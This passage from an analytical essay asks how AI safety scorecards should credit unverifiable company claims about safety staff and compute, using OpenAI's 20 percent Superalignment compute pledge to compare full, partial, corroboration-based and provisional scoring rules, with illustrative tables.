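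The index already separates these questions when it covers whistleblowing. One indicator measures how much of its policy a company has published, another measures the policy's quality, and a third measures how the company has treated people who speak up. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other suppression of dissent. Without the third indicator, Meta would have looked better than its conduct deserved.

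Safety resources could have the same three indicators: whether a company discloses its figures, how precisely it words its commitments, and whether it provides the staff and chips it promised. The first edition had an indicator similar to the third, one of 42, which covered compliance with public commitments, including any evidence that a company had broken them. The 2026 edition has an indicator for the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but none for promises in general.

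### Full credit at the five test dates

The scores below are a reconstruction of what a rater who followed the rule would have given OpenAI's pledge. The institute did not give these scores itself. It published its first index on December 11, 2024, about seven months after OpenAI began to dissolve the Superalignment team.

| Test date | Credited share of compute secured by July 2023 | Same amount as a share of all OpenAI's compute | Credited share if contrary evidence counts |
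|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Early May 2024 | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| End of May 2024 | 20% | 7% | Withdrawn, with no figure to replace it |
| August 2024 | 20% | 6% | Still withdrawn, or back to 20% on OpenAI's assurance |
| April 2026 | 20% | 1% | Withdrawn, or 1 to 2% for the former team |

A strict full-credit rater scores what the company says, and OpenAI never withdrew its pledge, so the credited share stays at 20 percent. The resignations and press reports don't affect the score. Neither does the end of the team, since OpenAI said in 2024 that the commitment had always covered the whole company.

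The column for all of OpenAI's compute again assumes a standing reservation and a total that triples every year, with no discount for doubt. A rater who published "20 percent" without saying what it was a percentage of would have credited OpenAI with far more than it promised. Scoring a claim as stated therefore takes some care and involves more judgement than its defenders might like.

Taking company statements at their word is easiest to defend in early May 2024, before anyone had publicly reported a shortage of compute. A rater who credited OpenAI that week with less than the 20 percent of compute it had promised would have been right, but only by guessing. The same guess would have penalized a company that was keeping an identical promise.

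The August 2024 statements are harder to score, because Jason Kwon's letter to the senators limited the 20 percent to compute already secured and Sam Altman's post on X did not. If OpenAI's July 2023 stock is 100 units and the total had grown to about 325, Kwon's version commits 20 units and Altman's commits 65. A rater who scored the most recent statement would have more than tripled OpenAI's credit a few months after the company broke up the team. Taking the company at its word doesn't settle which statement to credit. A sensible rater would prefer the formal letter to the social media post, but that requires an additional rule about which statements count.

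A rater can soften the rule by believing a claim until someone produces evidence against it. In that case, the score should have changed at the end of May 2024, when sources told Fortune that the team never got its 20 percent. But they didn't say how much it did get, so the rater could have withdrawn the credit but wouldn't have known what to replace it with.

Kwon's letter came about ten weeks after that article and neither refuted the sources nor supplied the missing figure. A rater who presumed that official statements are true might have restored credit for the full 20 percent anyway, while one who gave more weight to the half-dozen insiders would have waited for numbers. Adding an exception for contrary evidence therefore leaves the rater with a choice that the original rule was supposed to avoid.

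In April 2026, raters finally had a figure for the team's share of compute, 1 to 2 percent, although it left out safety work elsewhere in the company. If that is a share of the July 2023 compute on which the pledge was based, a rater who had credited the team with the full pledge overstated its share by a factor of 10 to 20.

### Evidence against the rule from the same index

The Future of Life Institute doesn't recommend believing companies, and it calls its inability to verify their claims a significant limitation, given the high stakes. The assumption that companies are truthful is also hard to defend given one of the institute's main findings, that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute concluded that this makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety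 practice".

That finding comes from comparing what leaders say with their companies' business decisions and lobbying, so it is evidence about how well companies' words match their conduct when outsiders can see both. It doesn't show that any staffing or compute figure is false, since a company can fight a safety bill while reporting its headcount honestly. But a rater who gives full credit assumes that the match is better for claims outsiders can't check, and it is hard to see why it would be.

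The institute also limits the use of promises in parts of the index. In Risk Assessment, it focuses on tests that companies have carried out, and explicitly not on stated commitments. In Current Harms, it looks for demonstrated results. A pledge like OpenAI's would have earned no credit in either domain.

Journalism provides another check. The Future of Life Institute writes that investigative reporting played an important role by revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. On safety staffing, the institute's first edition cited an August 2024 Fortune article, which reported that 14 of about 30 researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left OpenAI that year. OpenAI had declined to take part in that edition's survey. A rater who relied only on official statements would have had little evidence except Jan Leike's figure of about 20 people on the Superalignment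 team, which was more than a year old and described a team that no longer existed.

The reviewers don't always take companies at their word. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping advanced AI safe and controllable, but hadn't published it because the field was still uncertain. The Future of Life Institute passed this on to the reviewers, who still gave Z.ai an F for Existential Safety. Z.ai's claim to have a ten-person safety team was also unverified, yet it helped the company's grade for Safety Frameworks. The difference may be justified, since a team of ten is a modest claim and an unpublished plan gives reviewers nothing to assess. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential and sets no rule for discounting claims, so neither Z.ai nor a reader can tell how much of each statement the reviewers believed.

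## The case for partial credit

A rater who thinks a company's statement deserves partial credit can discount it in two ways. The rater can credit only the minimum its wording commits the company to, in case the promise is smaller than it sounds. Or the rater can weight the statement by the chance that it is true, in case the company doesn't keep its promise.

### The least that the wording promises

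Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024. On May 4, a commenter posting as Dan H objected that the scorecard did not reflect OpenAI's compute pledge, which he called "a huge commitment". He described it as a hard commitment of 20 percent of compute, or roughly 20 percent of the budget, to the Superalignment team. Stein-Perlman agreed that such commitments were worth noticing, but replied that this one covered only the compute secured by July 2023, for use over four years. Because compute use was growing exponentially, he argued, that might be very little by 2027. He allowed that Dan H might have private information, but said that on the public evidence "the minimum consistent with the commitment is quite little".

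This was ten days before Ilya Sutskever announced he was leaving OpenAI, and nobody had yet complained in public about the team's compute. Stein-Perlman relied entirely on the wording. Dan H replied the next day with hearsay from inside OpenAI but didn't dispute the point about the wording.

Many people had read the pledge as Dan H did. In his July 2023 column *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of its compute resources to the team. He too left out "to date" and assigned all the compute to one team. He was arguing that OpenAI should pause, so he had no obvious wish to flatter it.

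The minimum is small even if OpenAI delivers it in full. If OpenAI's compute triples every year, an even split of the pledge comes to 0.5 percent of the compute it will use over the four years. Stein-Perlman wrote in the same reply that it would be nice if a company committed even 5 percent of its compute to safety, ten times that share.

A rater can turn this into a scoring rule by listing what the claim leaves open, such as the denominator, the period and the kind of work, and taking the smallest value the wording allows for each. The rater doesn't have to judge anyone's honesty, and two raters with the same text should get similar results. The rule also works for contradictory statements. Jason Kwon's letter and Sam Altman's post described the pledge differently in August 2024, and under this rule a rater would have scored the smaller version.

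Stein-Perlman was strict about crediting actions as well as promises. When another commenter suggested giving Google DeepMind credit for letting the UK's AI Safety Institute test a model before release, he replied that the company shouldn't get too much credit because the institute seemed to have received only a version with its safety training and filters in place.

The main difficulty with a minimum is deciding how strictly to read the promise. OpenAI gave no schedule, so on the strictest reading it owed nothing before the final year, and a rater would have given it no credit at any of the five test dates. Crediting an even split instead requires a convention, such as assuming that a company spreads a promise evenly unless it says otherwise. The rule can also be unfair to a company that words its promises loosely and then exceeds them, and it doesn't protect against a company that delivers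 less than the minimum.

Dan H's complaint implies that the pledge had earned OpenAI no visible credit on the 2024 scorecard, and Stein-Perlman didn't contradict him. The rebuilt scorecard at AI Lab Watch (2025) shows how much such credit could matter. In July 2025, OpenAI scored 37 percent for boosting safety research, which covers publishing research and helping outside researchers and made up 14 percent of the overall score. It scored 0 percent for planning, which made up 6 percent. Full marks for planning would have raised OpenAI's overall score from 17 to 23 percent, above Google DeepMind's 21 but below Anthropic's 27.

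### Weighting a claim by its chance of being true

Suppose instead that the rater accepts the larger reading of a claim but doubts the company. The rater can then average the two possible outcomes:

**credited share = r × c + (1 − r) × b**

Here *c* is the share the company claims, *b* is the baseline share the rater would expect without the claim, and *r* is the probability that the claim holds. If we read OpenAI's pledge as a standing reservation, *c* is 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. If *b* is 2 percent and *r* is 0.5, the credited share is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2, or 11 percent. The values of *r* and *b* are illustrative, as are all the probabilities below.

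The formula includes a baseline because a company that breaks a safety promise usually still does some safety work. Staffing gives a rough idea of how much. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put safety teams at under 5 percent of staff at one large AI company, under 3 percent at two others, under 2 percent at a fourth and under 1 percent at a fifth. These figures make a baseline of 2 percent plausible, though the share of compute could be lower because safety research often uses fewer chips per person than other work.

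The credited share, in percent, changes with *r* and *b* as follows when the claim is 20 percent:

| Illustrative r | b = 0 | b = 2 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.5 |

With a baseline *b* of 2, each increase of 0.1 in *r* adds 1.8 points to the score. The baseline hardly matters when the rater trusts the claim, but it makes up about half the score or more when *r* is 0.1. A rater who has stopped believing a company should therefore spend the remaining effort on estimating *b*.

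The claim and the baseline must also be shares of the same total. If the July 2023 stock is 100 units and OpenAI's compute was tripling yearly, the total had grown to about 250 units by early May 2024. Two percent of that is 5 units, or 5 percent of the July 2023 stock. By about August 2025, 2 percent of the total would have exceeded the 20 units OpenAI had pledged. A rater who put those numbers into the formula would give OpenAI more credit for breaking its promise than for keeping it. Setting *c* no lower than *b* fixes this, but then the pledge adds nothing to the score.

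### Updating after the reports of May 2024

When new evidence comes out, the rater can revise *r* with Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. By the end of May 2024, the evidence included Jan Leike's posts and the account that half a dozen sources gave Fortune. Suppose such reports have a probability of 0.05 when a company keeps its pledge and 0.6 when it doesn't. Starting from 0.5, the new value is

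**r = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.08**

and the credited share falls from 11 percent to about 3.4 percent.

The starting value still matters after the update, as these figures with a baseline of 2 show:

| Illustrative starting r | Credited share before | r after the reports | Credited share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.6% | 0.02 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.08 | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 18.2% | 0.43 | 9.7% |

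Raters could reasonably start from different values. In a comment on the AI Lab Watch launch, Linch asked how much to judge companies by their visible actions and how much by their incentives. He noted that Google DeepMind's employees hold stock in Alphabet, a large company whose value depends on much besides AI. A rater who cares about incentives might therefore trust a safety promise from Google DeepMind more than the same promise from OpenAI.

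The 0.05 is the most questionable input. A team can run short of compute at a company that is keeping its word, especially if the promise covers other teams too. Stein-Perlman quoted Leike's statement that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, which shows a serious conflict but doesn't specify an amount of compute. If a rater had only Leike's posts and thought they had a probability of 0.2 under a kept pledge, *r* would fall to 0.25 and the credited share to 6.5 percent. The Fortune article justifies a larger drop, but it isn't wholly separate evidence, because its anonymous sources described the same team and perhaps the same refused requests.

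The right probabilities also depend on what counts as keeping the promise. If OpenAI owed only an even split, *c* is 5, and refused requests are less surprising at a company that is meeting its obligation. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the credited share falls from 3.5 to 3 percent. A rater who combined this narrow reading with a probability would barely have changed the score in May 2024. Most of the drop from 11 to 3.4 comes from the generous reading of the pledge.

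### Partial credit at the five test dates

The table applies each form separately. Shares are measured against the compute secured by July 2023. The narrow reading assumes an even split, and the weighted score uses a claim of 20 and a baseline of 2.

| Test date | Narrow reading | Illustrative r | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 5% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Early May 2024 | 5% | 0.5 | 11% |
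| End of May 2024 | 5% | 0.08 | 3.4% |
| August 2024 | 5% for any safety work | 0.05 | 2.9% |
| April 2026 | 5% for any safety work | 0.01 | 2.2% |

The narrow reading stays at 5 percent through the resignations because it depends on the commitment's wording. That wording changed in August 2024, when Kwon's letter extended the commitment to any safety work, so a rater who scores only research on future systems would now give no credit.

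Kwon's letter slightly lowers the weighted score, even though he said that OpenAI was upholding its commitment. A company would probably say that whether or not it had kept its promise, but one that had kept it would have had a good reason to give senators the figure, and Kwon gave none. If the probability of giving an assurance without a figure is 0.5 for a company that kept its promise and 0.75 for one that didn't, *r* falls from 0.08 to 0.05.

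For April 2026, the table assumes that a report of 1 to 2 percent is six times as likely if OpenAI broke the pledge as if it kept it. This may count some evidence twice, since the New Yorker and Fortune could have spoken to the same people, but the score moves by less than a point. The reported figure is more useful as a replacement for the guessed baseline, *b*. Setting *b* to 1.5 gives a credited share of 1.7 percent, provided the New Yorker's figure is a share of the July 2023 compute.

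If it is, the narrow reading came closest in early May 2024, at 5 percent, compared with 11 for the weighted score and 20 for full credit. Stein-Perlman read the pledge carefully, but he hadn't predicted that executives would refuse the team's requests. If OpenAI had kept a standing reservation of 20 percent, the narrow reading would have been the furthest off. The weighted score of 11 was bound to be wrong, because the rater expected the truth to be either 20 or 2, but it minimizes the average squared error if the rater's probability is right.

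### Is the probability only an opinion?

The most obvious objection to the weighted score is that *r* is the rater's opinion presented as a number. Readers have made similar complaints about Stein-Perlman's scores in general. One reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* called it "silly to give a score based on guesswork" and asked him to drop the percentages. Another asked why the site showed so many numbers if he had doubts about them. Stein-Perlman replied to the second that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed information that more conservative alternatives would lose. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find where companies differ most.

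Those replies support using scores as a guide to the underlying material, but they don't show that any particular number is right. A better reply is that every rule involves a probability. A rater who gives full credit acts as if *r* were 1, which is also an opinion and usually a less plausible one. If the rater writes down 0.5, readers can at least see the assumption and dispute it.

Readers can also check a rater's probabilities over time. If a rater assigns 0.5 to many claims, about half should turn out to be true. But outsiders rarely learn whether resourcing claims are true, and a few cases prove little. If ten claims each had an even chance of being true, three or fewer would turn out to be true about one time in six. A rater could need many years to build a convincing record.

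Companies will dispute their discounts, especially if a competitor gets a better one. A rater can reduce these disputes by publishing a discount for each type of claim before scoring anyone. For example, the rater might set *r* at 0.9 for a report of past compute use with a stated denominator, 0.7 for a current headcount, 0.5 for a promise with a schedule and 0.3 for a promise without one. OpenAI's pledge would then have started at 7.4 percent instead of 11. The company could still object to the scale, but the type of its claim would be clear.

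AI Lab Watch already does something similar, weighting its criteria by their current importance for safety and by how much signal they provide. A criterion that reveals little therefore counts for less at every company. The site publishes its category weights but acknowledges they are "largely judgment calls".

A uniform discount penalizes honest companies. Suppose one company truthfully claims 10 percent and another claims 20 percent but provides only 2 percent. With *r* at 0.5 and *b* at 2, the honest company loses 4 points and gets 6, while the other still gets 11. The discount shrinks all the gaps between companies that make claims by the same proportion, so it can never change their order. It can only make resourcing claims count for less relative to other evidence. It even penalizes companies for disclosing small numbers, since a company that admits to 1 percent gets 1.5 while a silent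 company gets the baseline of 2.

To reward honest companies, a rater has to give them a higher *r*, most naturally based on their record of keeping promises. Some evidence about these records exists. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies retreating from earlier commitments, although it also describes them as the industry's leaders in safety practices. AI Lab Watch keeps a page of integrity incidents, such as broken promises and misleading statements.

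Counting incidents would be misleading, however. Stein-Perlman warned that OpenAI and Anthropic have more incidents partly because they make more public commitments. He knew of none at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, but attributed this to the company never talking about safety. He also thought living in the San Francisco Bay Area affected what he heard. He had meant to compare the companies overall, but gave up because he had little confidence in his judgements, especially those he could justify to others.

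Dividing by the number of promises fixes part of this problem. One standard method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken promise to the record before calculating the rate. A company that kept 36 of 40 promises gets 37/42, or 0.88, while a company that made no promises gets 0.5 instead of a clean record. The rate is still only a guide, because companies may take the most care to keep promises that outsiders can check.

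Finally, a rater can publish a range instead of a single score. If reasonable values of *r* ran from 0.3 to 0.7 in July 2023, the credited share was between 7.4 and 14.6 percent. After the reports of May 2024, the same starting values give 2.6 and 4.9 percent. The range shows readers how much the score depends on the rater's opinion, and how much that dependence shrank once evidence came out. The drawback is that two companies with overlapping ranges have no clear order, which may frustrate readers of a league table, although I think it usually reflects what the rater knows.

 

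### How expert panels discount without saying so

Many raters already give partial credit without publishing a discount. When reviewers use judgement to grade a company's statement, each decides privately how far to believe it. Suppose three reviewers assess OpenAI's pledge using *r* values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With a baseline of 2 percent, they would credit OpenAI with 18.2, 11 and 3.8 percent. The average is 11 percent, the same as if all three had chosen 0.5, so a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the reviewers agreed.

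Reviewers sometimes state the doubts behind a grade in their comments. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), one reviewer complained that companies usually fail to explain how a safety test relates to the risk it is supposed to measure. That is a good reason to give the tests less credit, but readers can't tell from the comment how many points the reviewer took off, or whether the other reviewers did the same.

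Reviewers also have to make private judgements about missing answers. For the index published in December 2025, they had public material on eight companies but survey responses from only five, according to Fortune (2025). One reviewer could have treated a missing answer as a sign that a company had little to report, while another ignored it. They would then have been choosing different baselines in the formula.

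These hidden discounts make it hard to interpret changes in a grade. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C in summer 2026. Readers can't tell from the letter alone whether its practices got worse or the reviewers came to trust its statements less.

Panels are more flexible than a fixed formula because an expert can notice when a claim is unusually specific, or conflicts with something else the company has said, and adjust for it without waiting for a new rule. A panel could keep that flexibility and still show how much it discounts unverified claims by asking each reviewer to write down the probability that each important resourcing claim is true. The Future of Life Institute could publish the median and spread of those probabilities while keeping individual grades confidential, as it does now.

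## The case for giving no credit without corroboration

A rater who follows the corroboration rule doesn't have to estimate the chance that a claim is true or decide how narrowly to read it. If OpenAI says it is giving safety a fifth of its secured compute and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this, the rater credits none of it. OpenAI can raise the score by supplying proof.

### Why the company should have to prove its claim

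A company already has the evidence for its own staffing and compute claims. OpenAI's managers could have looked up the Superalignment team's share of compute at any time, while outsiders had to wait for someone to leak it. A company also chooses whether to make a claim at all and benefits if people believe it, so it seems fair that the company should have to prove the claim.

Companies can also make it harder for outsiders to disprove a claim. Kahn reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticized it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork. Still, people who knew how much compute the team was getting had a financial reason to keep quiet. A rater who took the lack of complaints before May 2024 as a good sign would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

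Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since competitors could learn from a detailed account of their chips. But a percentage reveals less than a chip count, and Anthropic has already published a percentage for one week in July 2026. A company that won't publish even that could let an outsider check the figure in confidence.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made the general argument three years before OpenAI's pledge. Several of its 59 authors, including Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI. The paper argued that AI developers should earn society's trust rather than assume it, and compared AI with aviation. Passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer, it argued, because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of the company's publicity about safety.

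They also described how engineers argue that a nuclear plant or an aircraft is safe. The engineers set out claims, arguments and evidence, and treat any claim without a justification as an assumption. A regulator may grant a safety certificate only if the whole case is convincing. The corroboration rule puts a similar burden on AI companies, but a rater who publishes a zero appears to say that the company does nothing, whereas a regulator can withhold a certificate without saying that the plant is dangerous.

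On compute, Brundage and colleagues found that even developers who wanted to make verifiable claims had no standard way to measure what they used. Counting arithmetic operations can mislead, for example, because an operation on 8-bit numbers needs different hardware from one on 64-bit numbers. They proposed that one or more AI companies account for the compute behind a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. An auditor who knew the company's total compute could then notice if the total was much larger than the project's share, and ask how the rest was used.

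To check OpenAI's pledge, a rater would have needed more than this, because the 20 percent was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured. Brundage and colleagues stopped short of recommending comprehensive compute reporting for everyone because the accounting was costly and its benefits uncertain.

They didn't recommend scoring unproved claims at zero, either. They wanted confidence in a claim to be proportional to the evidence, and warned against both "blind trust" and "blind rejection". This fits partial credit at least as well as it fits the corroboration rule. Their argument shows that companies should provide evidence, but not what score a rater should give them until they do.

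Zach Stein-Perlman took a similar position when he announced a page of company commitments on AI Lab Watch. He wrote that a company taking a good action should usually announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate that it is doing it, partly so that it can get credit. In *Questions for labs*, he also criticized companies for taking credit when it was very unclear that they deserved it. His example was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. He argued that Anthropic had not published enough for outsiders to know whether its big investors could abolish the trust.

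In practice he was more flexible than the corroboration rule would allow. He raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48 after one of its employees sent him corrections and clarified some of the company's policies. Some of what the employee told him had not been public before.

### What the White House study counted as evidence

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and researching risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on public information available by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest,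 at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

For the item on safety resources, Wang and colleagues looked for a named team with sufficient resources and authority, because the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. Only Google and the chatbot developer Inflection passed. OpenAI got 0 because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team. The evidence for Google and Inflection was mostly about authority, such as including the team's assessments in the process before a model's launch. It didn't show how many people or chips either team had.

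Companies got 0 on an item if they published nothing or their evidence fell short. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a silent company might be keeping its promise, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. But they considered it fair to judge companies on what they disclosed, because the commitments were public and the companies had spoken in favor of transparency. They also thought companies could probably reveal more without hurting their finances, reputation or security.

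Giving a lab zero for something it hasn't disclosed is easier to defend when the rating measures disclosure itself. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives OpenAI a 0 for the instructions it provides to the people who generate its training data. OpenAI didn't disclose those instructions, so the score is right whatever they contain.

Wang and colleagues defined public evidence as the companies' own publications. They said they excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that companies could control their scores by deciding what to publish. A few entries cite outside sources, such as a US government list of the companies in its AI safety consortium, but the study mostly follows a documentation rule, under which a company can earn credit by publishing a specific account of what it does. The corroboration rule requires someone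 else to support that account.

These two rules could have produced opposite scores for OpenAI's pledge. OpenAI's July 2023 post named a team and promised it resources, so a rater who accepted company documents might have given the pledge full credit. The same rater would have had to ignore Kahn's article and the New Yorker's figure because both came from the press. Under the corroboration rule, the post earns no credit and the press reports are the best evidence available.

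Wang and colleagues also credited companies for good steps even when their other conduct contradicted those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. A rater who treated compute the same way would credit a company for announcing a compute budget for safety even if its executives kept refusing the safety team's requests.

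The documentation rule is still stricter than full credit. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as fulfilling one commitment, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point because Salesforce didn't say the program covered its AI systems. They also had to use a lot of judgement. Two of them scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, before the whole group settled the rest.

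The argument that companies hold the data and can release them supports the documentation rule more directly than the corroboration rule. Any company can publish its figures, but to corroborate them it needs an outsider whose evidence the rater will accept.

### No credit at the five test dates

A rater who followed the corroboration rule would have given OpenAI's pledge the same score at every test date.

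| Test date | Evidence from outside OpenAI's own statements | Credited share |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | None | 0% |
| Early May 2024 | Secondhand remarks that the team had a lot of compute | 0% |
| End of May 2024 | Kahn's sources, who said the team got nothing close to 20 percent | 0% |
| August 2024 | Nothing new, since Jason Kwon's letter and Altman's post were company statements | 0% |
| April 2026 | The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent for a team that no longer existed | 0% |

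A rater might have hesitated only in early May 2024. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's launch post, Dan H wrote that he had heard OpenAI employees complain that Superalignment had too much compute while they had too little. He had also noticed team members talking about their compute as a real strategic asset. A rater who accepted this as corroboration would have credited OpenAI's pledge about two weeks before Kahn's article appeared. The remarks could have been accurate even if the pledge was unmet, because a team of about 25 people can have more compute per person than its colleagues and still have far less than a fifth of the company's total compute.

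A score of zero is only one or two points below the 1 to 2 percent that Tech Brew relayed from the New Yorker. In early May 2024, every other rule was further from that figure, including the narrow reading at 5 percent.

This ranking again depends on the missing total. If the reported figure is a share of all OpenAI's compute in May 2024, it would equal about 2.5 to 5 percent of the July 2023 stock, and the narrow reading was at least as close to the actual amount as an estimate of zero.

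### A kept pledge would also have scored zero

Suppose OpenAI had reserved the full 20 percent for the team from the first day and published nothing more about it. A rater in July 2023 would have had the same blog post and no outside evidence, and would still have given a zero, which would have been wrong by 20 points. The rule worked well for this pledge because the team got very little compute, but it gave raters no way to detect that.

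Whether zero credit or full credit is more accurate over many pledges depends on how often companies keep them. If a kept pledge delivers 20 percent and a broken one delivers 1.5 percent, the middle of the reported range, then a score of zero is off by 20 points when the company keeps its pledge and by 1.5 when it doesn't. Full credit is right in the first case and off by 18.5 points in the second. The average errors are equal when companies keep about 46 percent of their pledges, and zero is the better score when they keep fewer. One broken pledge is very little evidence of how often companies keep their pledges.

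A score that starts at zero also can't fall. The reports of May 2024 sharply lowered the weighted score, but a corroboration score would have stayed at zero. Readers who relied on that score would have missed the most important news about the pledge. To avoid this, a rater would have to mark broken promises separately from unproved ones.

The rule also hides differences between companies. Suppose Company A gives 15 percent of its compute to safety and Company B gives 1 percent. Both report their figures truthfully, but neither has proof, so both get zero. Full credit would score both correctly. Partial credit that assumes each claim has an even chance of being true, and a 2 percent share if it is false, would give A 8.5 and B 1.5. Those scores are inexact but in the right order.

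If Company B falsely claimed 15 percent, a rater could not tell the companies apart under any of the three rules without further evidence. The corroboration rule would at least not reward B for lying. The rule therefore loses the most information when companies are honest, which is also when raters need the rule least.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a lack of proof is evidence against a claim, because a company with a good figure would prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often companies with true claims publish proof. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and that a company with a false claim can never prove it. If 95 percent of companies with true claims publish proof, the chance that an unproved claim is true is only 0.05/1.05, or about 5 percent, and a score of zero is nearly right. If only 5 percent do, the chance is 0.95/1.95, or about 49 percent,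 so the rater learns almost nothing from the missing proof.

Proof is still rare for compute claims, so they are probably closer to the second case. Companies may also have ordinary reasons for not answering a rater. Stein-Perlman gave companies a week to answer his questions about their safety practices, and only one person replied, in a personal capacity. A reader pointed out that a company's lawyers would want to review at least one of the answers, about what Anthropic owed its investors. The argument for giving a zero should get stronger as proof becomes easier to provide and more companies provide it.

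### Zero, blank or provisional credit

A rater can require proof without scoring every unproved claim as zero. The rater can instead mark the item "not shown", leave it out of the average, or give provisional credit that expires.

To compare them, suppose a rating has 100 points, of which 10 are for safety compute. A company gets all 10 for giving safety 20 percent of its compute and proportionally fewer for giving less. Companies A and B have each earned 60 of the other 90 points. A gives safety 15 percent of its compute and B gives 1 percent, so a rater who could see their logs would give A 7.5 points and B half a point.

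| Treatment of the unproved claim | Company A's total | Company B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Score with full knowledge | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Zero | 60 | 60 |
| "Not shown", with the possible range | 60 to 70 | 60 to 70 |
| Left out of the average | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Half credit until the deadline | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| After the deadline, still without proof | 60 | 60 |

"Not shown" is the most accurate description because it doesn't imply that the company does nothing. The rater can publish the range to show readers that 10 points are in doubt. But the companies still look identical, and ranking them by the bottom of the range has the same effect as giving them zeros.

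Leaving the item out means dividing 60 by 90 instead of 100. In effect, the rater assumes that each company does as well on safety compute as on everything else. This favors companies with good scores elsewhere. One with 81 of the other 90 points would rise from 81 to 90, while one with 27 would rise only to 30. Under this method, Company B would also lose about 6 points by proving its true figure.

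Provisional credit is the only alternative here that keeps A ahead of B, because it makes some use of their claims. Until the deadline, it has the same weakness as partial credit, since B could get 63.8 by falsely claiming 15 percent. But B couldn't keep those points without proof.

The same choices greatly affect the White House scores. Adobe met 11 of the 30 items. On nine others, Wang and colleagues found some evidence but judged it insufficient, and on ten they found nothing relevant. They found nothing relevant on seven items for Nvidia and one for OpenAI. The table recalculates the scores, changing only the items without evidence. All three companies had signed the commitments, so provisional credit here means half a point for each promise that is still unproved.

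| Treatment of items without evidence | Adobe | Nvidia | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, as in the study | 37% | 50% | 83% |
| "Not shown", with the possible range | 37 to 70% | 50 to 73% | 83 to 87% |
| Left out of the average | 55% | 65% | 86% |
| Half credit until the deadline | 53% | 62% | 85% |

Leaving out the missing items keeps the order the same but cuts OpenAI's lead over Adobe from 47 points to 31. Adobe's score rises the most because it published the least. Its 55 percent covers only 20 of the 30 items, which a reader could not tell from the score alone, so a rater who leaves items out should also publish how many it counted.

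Leaving an item blank is easier to justify when it doesn't apply to a company. Wang and colleagues gave companies the point in such cases, so Anthropic got full marks for watermarking audio and images, which its models don't produce. Palantir got three points for protecting model weights, although as far as they knew it didn't develop frontier models. Its total is 47 percent with those points, 41 percent if the items are left blank and 37 percent if they count as zeros.

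The study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for the security of model weights, but its results give 23 percent. Counting Palantir as 0 produces the lower average, and counting it as 100 produces the higher one.

Provisional credit seems the best of these options for a new promise, provided the deadline is short. A one-year deadline would have been too long for OpenAI's pledge, because the credit would have lasted until July 2024, after the Superalignment team was disbanded. Wang and colleagues suggested that six months after making a commitment, companies could report what they have done. With that deadline and half credit, OpenAI would have received 10 percent in July 2023 and nothing from January 2024, four months before the team's problems became public.

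Six months may be too little time to deliver much of a four-year promise, even for a company that intends to keep it, so the rater could instead ask for a schedule and a first figure that an outsider has checked. Only new evidence should extend the credit. If repeating the promise were enough, Kwon's letter of July 2024 would have earned OpenAI another six months at 10 percent.

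## Which outside evidence is good enough to count as corroboration?

A rater who gives credit only for new evidence has to decide in advance what will qualify. If a company won't let outsiders inspect its records, the rater can use leaked documents, court testimony, former staff, current staff, published research, public profiles and gossip. The table ranks these from 1 (best) to 7, separately for compute and staff.

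| Evidence | Compute | Staff | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents seen by reporters | 1 | 1 | An exact figure, with its total and date | The person leaking them chooses which ones to leak |
| Sworn testimony | 2 | 2 | What a witness saw, tested by opposing lawyers | Lawyers may not ask about resources, and the witness may be repeating others |
| Named former staff | 3 | 3 | An estimate from someone readers can identify and question | Direct knowledge ends when the person leaves |
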